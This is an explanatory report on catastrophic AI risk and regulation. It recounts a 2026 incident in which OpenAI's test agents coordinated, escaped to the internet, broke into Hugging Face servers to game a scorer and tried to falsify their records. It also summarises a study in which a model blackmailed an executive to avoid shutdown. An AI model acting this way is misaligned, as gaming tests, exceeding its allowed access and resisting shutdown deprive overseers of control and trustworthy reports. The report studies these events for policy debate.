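In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet, and began attacking outside systems, searching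 for anything that might help them pass.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents assigned each other jobs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, with some small successes.

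METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, which is a petty reason to break into another company. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they acted on the assumption that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. Attempts at complex cheating became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and the training then reinforced them. Ordinary management failures also contributed. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests. It says the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related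 security problem in early July did not grasp their significance. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", isolated the main model responsible and paused some of its training.

METR's investigation was limited because its three researchers spent only six days on site, they relied on often-unreliable AI tools to read most of the agents' records, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Other cases suggest that the incident wasn't isolated. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also broke into real systems during testing, and METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

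The European Commission responded by testing its new powers over AI companies. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that it was also looking into an earlier incident, in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that it could open formal investigations that month and eventually impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Trump administration saw more danger in slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted its answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

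The incident is about the best evidence we could get before a disaster that training doesn't reliably fix an AI's goals. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and some of them noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task and went ahead. But others refused to take part, and OpenAI later found that the same kind of model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Training seems to have produced inconsistent behaviour rather than a fixed bad goal. That is better than uniform malice, but it makes behaviour in a new setting hard to predict.

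### Could people correct or stop it?

An AI system could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, has more access and avoids interference, so a capable planner may seek these things whatever its ultimate goal. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did this on a small scale when they collected passwords and tried to doctor records.

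Anthropic tested the idea more directly in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers had models handle email at an invented company, where the messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The experiment does show that a model can come up with blackmail as a way to stay in operation without anyone suggesting it.

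People could still shut down all of these systems. The worry is that a superintelligence would foresee an attempt to shut it down, and might behave well in tests until nobody could stop it. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of safety as the system became more capable.

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that if models become more capable than the people who train them, people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. Greater capability alone doesn't imply this, since company directors routinely manage engineers who are far better at engineering than they are. But directors can do so because the engineers need their salaries, answer to courts and can't copy themselves, and none of that would necessarily apply to a superintelligent system.

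Irreversibility is the premise with the least direct evidence, and little could exist in advance. The Hugging Face attack was reversible. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that would be harder to undo, since they would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Even then, losing control would not necessarily mean that everyone died. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguishes the two outcomes in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently without better alignment, and says most people "could" die in that case. Possible causes include engineered diseases, attacks on the infrastructure that keeps people fed, or a slower loss of the resources people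 depend on.

### Dangers from AI that obeys

A system that does exactly what it is told could also cause a catastrophe. Someone might use it to design a biological weapon, which today takes rare skills. Martin cites an Anthropic report that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its models for research that could help with such weapons. These attempts don't show that the models could provide that help, and experts disagreed over how alarming the report was. But a model that could replace a team of skilled biologists would remove one of the main obstacles to developing these weapons.

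A small group could also use superintelligence to seize power. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and superintelligence could do the work of officials and other workers. A leader who no longer depended on any of these people might never have to give up power.

Rivalry between states could cause a war before anyone builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that a government which expects its rival to build it first has a reason to strike while it still can. AI capability is hard to measure, unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, so each side may overrate its own strength or the other's progress. Rendall and colleagues also think that racing encourages both sides to cut corners on safety, which makes loss of control more likely.

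Solving the technical problem of alignment would reduce the risk of losing control, but it would do little about these other dangers. An AI that reliably followed orders could make it easier to seize power.

### What do experts believe?

Surveys can show how widely specialists share the concern, but not whether the argument is correct, since no expert has experience of superintelligence.

The best-known survey, from 2023, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the organisers defend their method, reports a median answer of 5% on most wordings and 10% on one. These figures are dated, because the researchers answered before AI agents could do much on their own.

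For a newer estimate, the most useful source is Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
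|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the one relevant to superintelligence. Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the same experts would presumably give higher odds to a disaster that killed one million. They made these forecasts a month before the Hugging Face incident.

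Some estimates are much more alarming because they define catastrophe more loosely. In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study like this one, participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count even if it killed nobody.

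Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, and few answers mentioned extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. This is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking, but it doesn't contradict the other surveys, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

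Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees gave an average estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, where the average had been 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though people can support such a policy without thinking extinction likely.

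### Warnings from inside the laboratories

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). His post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

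Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. NDTV also quoted him as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was concerned about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That weekend, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.

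These warnings call for some caution because people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Some people dismissed the warnings as marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. That explanation is less convincing, because a researcher resigned and accused his employer of recklessness, and AI stocks fell after Amodei's call. Laboratory staff see unreleased models and internal failures before outsiders do, so their views on how fast AI is improving deserve particular attention. But they mostly rely on the same arguments as everybody else when judging whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

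### The case for AI as a normal technology

The most developed sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect it to spread about as slowly. A new method has to become a product, and then hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise around it, which can take decades. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, society has time to adjust as AI spreads.

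They also distinguish intelligence from power. A highly intelligent system may be unable to do much harm if people limit what it can reach, so safety depends less on giving a model perfect goals than on access limits, audits, monitoring and ordinary cybersecurity. They doubt that anyone would hand important decisions to a system that badly misreads instructions, because it would first have to perform reliably in less critical work.

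The Hugging Face incident seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ordinary controls, since by OpenAI's own account its existing monitors would have caught the agents early. But it seems to weaken their point about trust, because the agents took access to Hugging Face without first earning it through a good record, during the kind of testing that is supposed to come before trust. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also offers little protection if the danger starts inside an AI company, which can immediately put a new model to work on its own research.

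Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a different objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans want to dominate because evolution shaped them that way, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. After the incident, this argument is no longer reassuring. The agents showed no sign of wanting to dominate anyone, but they broke into a company's servers because access was useful for passing a test.

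Progress has also made outdated the claims that language models could only recombine their training text, or would always need a person to guide them through long tasks. Sceptics who relied on those limits need a new argument, though those who stress bottlenecks and slow adoption do not, and they can fairly point to the alarmists' record. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That failed forecast shows that insiders can be badly wrong about timing, which is a reason to distrust confident dates, whether early or late.

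### From specialist argument to the UN

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. For decades, few people outside a small circle of researchers took up the idea. Müller and Bostrom (2016), who polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some still ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

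The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought warnings about AI to a new audience. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world must take such warnings seriously, and in July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The first two meetings of the dialogue were scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

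By September 2026, a poll had found that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Governments can discuss that risk through the UN's panel and dialogue, but the General Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI, leaving autonomous weapons to separate talks.

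## What does the law in force cover, and what does it leave out?

The law of armed conflict already forbids the mass killing that a drone swarm could carry out, but it does little to stop a government from buying the swarm. The main AI laws don't forbid building superintelligence. Some now require developers to assess and report catastrophic risks, though lawyers disagree about whether these laws cover a model that the company never releases. Two hypothetical cases, a defence ministry's swarm and a company's secret model, help show where the gaps are.

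### A defence ministry buys a swarm

No general rule of international humanitarian law bans a drone that searches an area for military trucks and attacks any it recognises without an operator's approval. States have outlawed a few weapons by treaty, such as blinding lasers. The general rules also forbid any weapon that nobody could aim at a military target, but they allow this drone because in some places it would hit only military trucks.

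The law in force regulates each attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, requires the people planning one to aim only at military targets and to call it off if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel an attack already under way if the target turns out to be civilian. That last duty is hard to meet with a swarm that has no radio link, since nobody would be able to notice the mistake.

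Whether an attack is lawful can depend more on where the drones fly than on how accurately they identify targets. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. On a road near the front with 90 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, the drones would attack about 81 trucks and probably no civilian vehicles. In a town with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian vehicles, they would attack 9 trucks and about 20 civilian vehicles. The weapon and its test results are the same in both places, but the attack on the town would very probably be illegal.

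The worst direct uses of the swarm are already illegal. Deliberately sending it after civilians would be a war crime, and a government that used it to massacre its own population could be committing genocide or crimes against humanity, even in peacetime. But the law mostly punishes people afterwards, and for most war crimes prosecutors have to show that someone intended the harm or knew it would happen. A commander who trusted an honest but mistaken test report might have committed no crime, however much harm the swarm did, although the state could still owe compensation.

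The law of armed conflict also has no test for whether a weapon makes war more likely. Two navies using fully lawful drones could still start a war by accident.

### Who reviews a weapon before an army uses it?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the part of the law of war closest to anticipatory governance. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ministry would therefore have to review the swarm before putting it into service. The ministry's lawyers would probably approve the swarm with conditions, such as keeping it out of towns.

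The Protocol doesn't require a state to disclose its review, so outsiders rarely know its conditions or whether the army follows them. Only a minority of states openly run such reviews. The US, Israel and India have not joined the Protocol, although the US reviews new weapons under its own policy. Drone makers may update their recognition software every few weeks, and the Protocol doesn't specify how big a change makes a weapon new.

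A more basic limit is that the review covers only legality. Reviewers could approve ten million drones as readily as 500, because the number doesn't affect whether an army can use each one lawfully. Yet the risk of a global catastrophe may depend more on the number than on anything else about the weapon.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

If the buyer were the US military, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, would impose more specific rules. It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. The directive requires weapon designs that leave the people in charge room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields it. One exemption covers supervised weapons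 that defend a ship or base against incoming attacks. The truck-hunting swarm wouldn't qualify, so it would need both approvals.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats at the UN said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and an officer might satisfy it just by deciding where and when to launch. An official quoted in Breaking Defense (2023) said that the directive does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

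The approvals are also not always required. The deputy defence secretary can waive them when the military need is urgent, and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

Just Security nevertheless interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. That would be a real restraint but not a very secure one, because the department's leaders issued the directive to their own staff and can rewrite it without asking Congress. In 2026, a White House memorandum on speeding up the military use of AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the 2023 directive.

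### Why AI laws leave the swarm out

The EU AI Act is the most extensive AI law in force, but it would not apply to the swarm. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*) justifies this partly on the grounds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for defence. The ministry would still be subject to the law of armed conflict, but that law would let it buy the swarm.

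The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the police bought the same drones to control crowds, the Act would apply, because law enforcement isn't defence. But Verfassungsblog warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A government that wanted to use drones against its own people would have a strong reason to call the operation national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a separate AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty leaves out national defence entirely. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only the states that ratify it.

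These exclusions have a reasonable basis. Member states never gave the EU control of their armed forces, and several would probably have refused any AI law that tried to take it. But the exclusions leave autonomous weapons to a body of law written mostly with human soldiers in mind, and talks on new rules have so far produced no treaty.

### A company keeps its best model to itself

Suppose a company in California trains a model far stronger than anything on the market and decides not to release it. Its employees, including some in New York and Dublin, use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor.

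This is close to what companies already do. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

A model can be more dangerous inside a company than on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may give them access to code and training runs that no customer would get. Regulators can learn about public models from user complaints, press coverage and independent tests, but they might not even know that an internal model exists.

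The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the invented model would easily exceed that threshold. The provider must test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

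Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says that the Commission can also enforce the duties against companies based in the US, and that it can fine a company just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. Even so, the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

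### Does EU law reach a model that nobody can buy?

These powers apply only if the Act does. On its face, the Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and the invented company has not placed its model on any market.

The argument that the Act applies anyway relies on a different term, "putting into service". A company puts an AI *system* into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Employees can't do much with a bare model, so the company has to make it part of a system by connecting it to tools, software and data. According to Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The Act would then apply once the company gave its staff in Dublin access. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include any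 business use.

Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect anyone's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exception seems not to cover the models at issue here. A recital can only help to interpret a law, so neither passage settles the matter.

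The research exemptions may be a bigger obstacle. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that neither should protect the invented company, because Article 2(8) covers only what happens before any use, and speeding up the development of a commercial product isn't purely scientific research. Pistillo considers Article 2(6) the harder question, but concludes that the exemptions support some carve-outs for internal use without excluding it altogether. The company could reply that designing the next model is research in any ordinary sense of the word, and a court could plausibly accept that.

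The company could also keep the model away from Dublin. On Pistillo's reading, the Act might still apply if employees in the EU used research that the model produced elsewhere. But if the model and its output both stayed in California, it is hard to see what would connect them to the EU before something went wrong.

### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But neither company had meant to test its models in the real world, and the Act doesn't specify what happens when a model gets there by itself.

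According to MLex (2026), the Commission's position is that internal use of this kind might count as placing a model on the market, and that the Commission would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called that "not enough for legal certainty". He argued that the risk arises once the technology exists, whether or not a company has launched it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that escape.

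By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions to leading developers include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

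Stanciuc reported in December that the decision on whether to open a formal case could be delayed until January, and that officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether that theory holds presumably depends on the outcome of the dispute over the research exemptions.

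Even if the Commission clearly won, it would have a problem with remedies. Article 93 lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, seems to be mistaken when he says that the AI Office can impose fines but cannot keep a model off the European market. But that power would hardly matter for the invented company, because its model isn't on the market.

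The Act does provide for early warnings. The European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and on 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement. But its members can only warn about what they know. Kwon and Casper note that developers must file detailed safety reports when they place a model on the market, while for purely internal models regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

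### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months.

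The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
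- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A million deaths is 20,000 times SB 53's threshold of 50, so the law covers far smaller disasters than most definitions of global catastrophe do. It still misses some large ones, such as a slow loss of human influence with no single incident. It also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, which could include a Pentagon swarm of autonomous weapons that ran on a frontier model.

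Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose the invented model copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody. The company might have to report this, but only under a separate category for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That seems backwards for a law about catastrophes, since an escape that hurts nobody is the kind of warning a government would most want.

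Kwon and Casper identify several other weaknesses. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. Developers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose, and the state has no independent way to check the summaries it receives. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer with the heaviest duties. The protections for whistleblowers may well matter more than the fines, because employees would probably be the first to know about a secret model.

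New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical provisions on internal use. It allows 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting most incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state, so regulators will at least know whom to ask. But it has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The invented company would be covered because of its New York office.

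Both laws rely on disclosure, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop a company from training or using a model. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit some deployments, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

China's main rules on generative AI would not apply to a Chinese company in the same position. The Interim Measures, in effect since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Ethics rules from the same year require expert review of research on some highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at stake. These rules might cover a powerful internal model, though their drafters don't seem to have had superintelligence in mind.

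Many other countries also have gaps in incident reporting. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They did not assess military AI.

### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Development | Internal use | Sale | Military use | Harm abroad |
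|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | No | No | Mostly no | Yes, in armed conflict | Yes |
| Article 36 reviews | Yes, for weapons | No | When a state buys a weapon | Before the weapon enters service | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapons | No | Pentagon purchases only | Yes, but not the CIA | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Mostly exempt | Disputed | Yes, in the EU | No | Only if it also affects the EU |
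| Council of Europe convention | Only tests that could affect rights | Yes, but states choose how to regulate companies | Yes, with the same choice | No | No specific rule |
| SB 53 | Partly, through safety frameworks | Yes | Yes | Not lawful federal activity | Yes |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Partly, through safety frameworks | Yes | Yes | No specific rule | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
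| Chinese rules | Ethics review for some research | Mostly no | Yes, for public services | No | Mostly no |

The largest gap appears when the two cases combine, as they would if a defence ministry secretly built superintelligence itself. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention would not cover the project because they exclude defence, and if the ministry were American, SB 53 would exclude it as lawful federal activity. Article 36 would require a review only if the system counted as a weapon or a means or method of warfare, and a government that used it for planning or research could deny that it did.

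### Can a contract do the work of a law?

A company can still refuse to sell its product for a dangerous use that the law allows. Anthropic tried to do this with the Pentagon. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that the company would let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The two sides fell out in February 2026, and a $200 million contract collapsed. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with the company.

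Neither humanitarian law nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits fully autonomous weapons as such. If Anthropic had agreed to the demand for "every lawful use", it would have agreed to those weapons, subject only to the Pentagon's own reviews.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters for how it fights. Commanders also have good reason not to depend on a product whose maker might object in the middle of a war.

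Anthropic won the broader of its two court cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Her order permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged, but it left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

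Anthropic had also brought a narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington, which was still pending in late August according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). On 25 September, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company from military contracts. That decision seems to have come in the narrower case. If so, it did not overturn Lin's ruling against the wider campaign.

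The contract terms were a poor substitute for law. They could bind the Pentagon only as long as it wanted to use Claude, and Anthropic could relax its own policy if it lost too much business. The terms also did not affect weapons that don't use Claude. The maker of the truck-hunting swarm could buy a cheap vision module without needing anything from Anthropic.

The refusal brought the question of autonomous weapons before the public and the courts, which the Pentagon's internal reviews were never likely to do. Lin's ruling may also make it easier for other companies to refuse, since it limits the government's power to punish them. But the military can still get what it wants elsewhere unless every capable supplier refuses, including any that the government sets up itself.

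## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but several of those best placed to build the weapons do not. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In November 2026, Russia and the United States kept the CCW's Seventh Review Conference from opening treaty negotiations. Government experts now have two years to write a text that may or may not be binding.

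### From informal meetings to a draft

The CCW is a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its parties can add protocols, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, so it was an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2013 they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings between 2014 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any of them can attend. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

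Since then, progress has mainly consisted of small changes to the experts' instructions. In December 2021, the parties told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, the parties asked them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's Dutch chair, notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that the parties hoped for a result before the end of 2025. The experts finished in September 2026.

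States put forward two quite different kinds of draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a collection kept by a disarmament monitoring group, includes a full draft protocol from 14 states, among them Peru, the Philippines and Nigeria, that would have created new law. The monitoring group's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and others that mostly spell out what existing humanitarian law requires of a new weapon. The UK and the US had sponsored an earlier version of these articles. Much of the later argument was about which kind of draft the experts were writing.

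Support for negotiations grew quickly towards the end. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) called a highlight of that month's session. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Halfway through the November conference, the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the count at 98. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiations, which is a looser test.

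UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed to states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) correctly predicted that states might not even have started negotiating by then, because they still disagreed about how to define the weapons and how people should control them.

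### How one state can stop 127 others

A proposal passes in the CCW only if no party objects. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real objections are not random, and a few governments make most of them, but the calculation shows why consensus favours the wording that commits states to the least.

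Many other international bodies let a majority settle disputes, at least over procedure, but in practice the CCW requires consensus even there. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement". The CCW's parties last agreed on new limits for a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. A later protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

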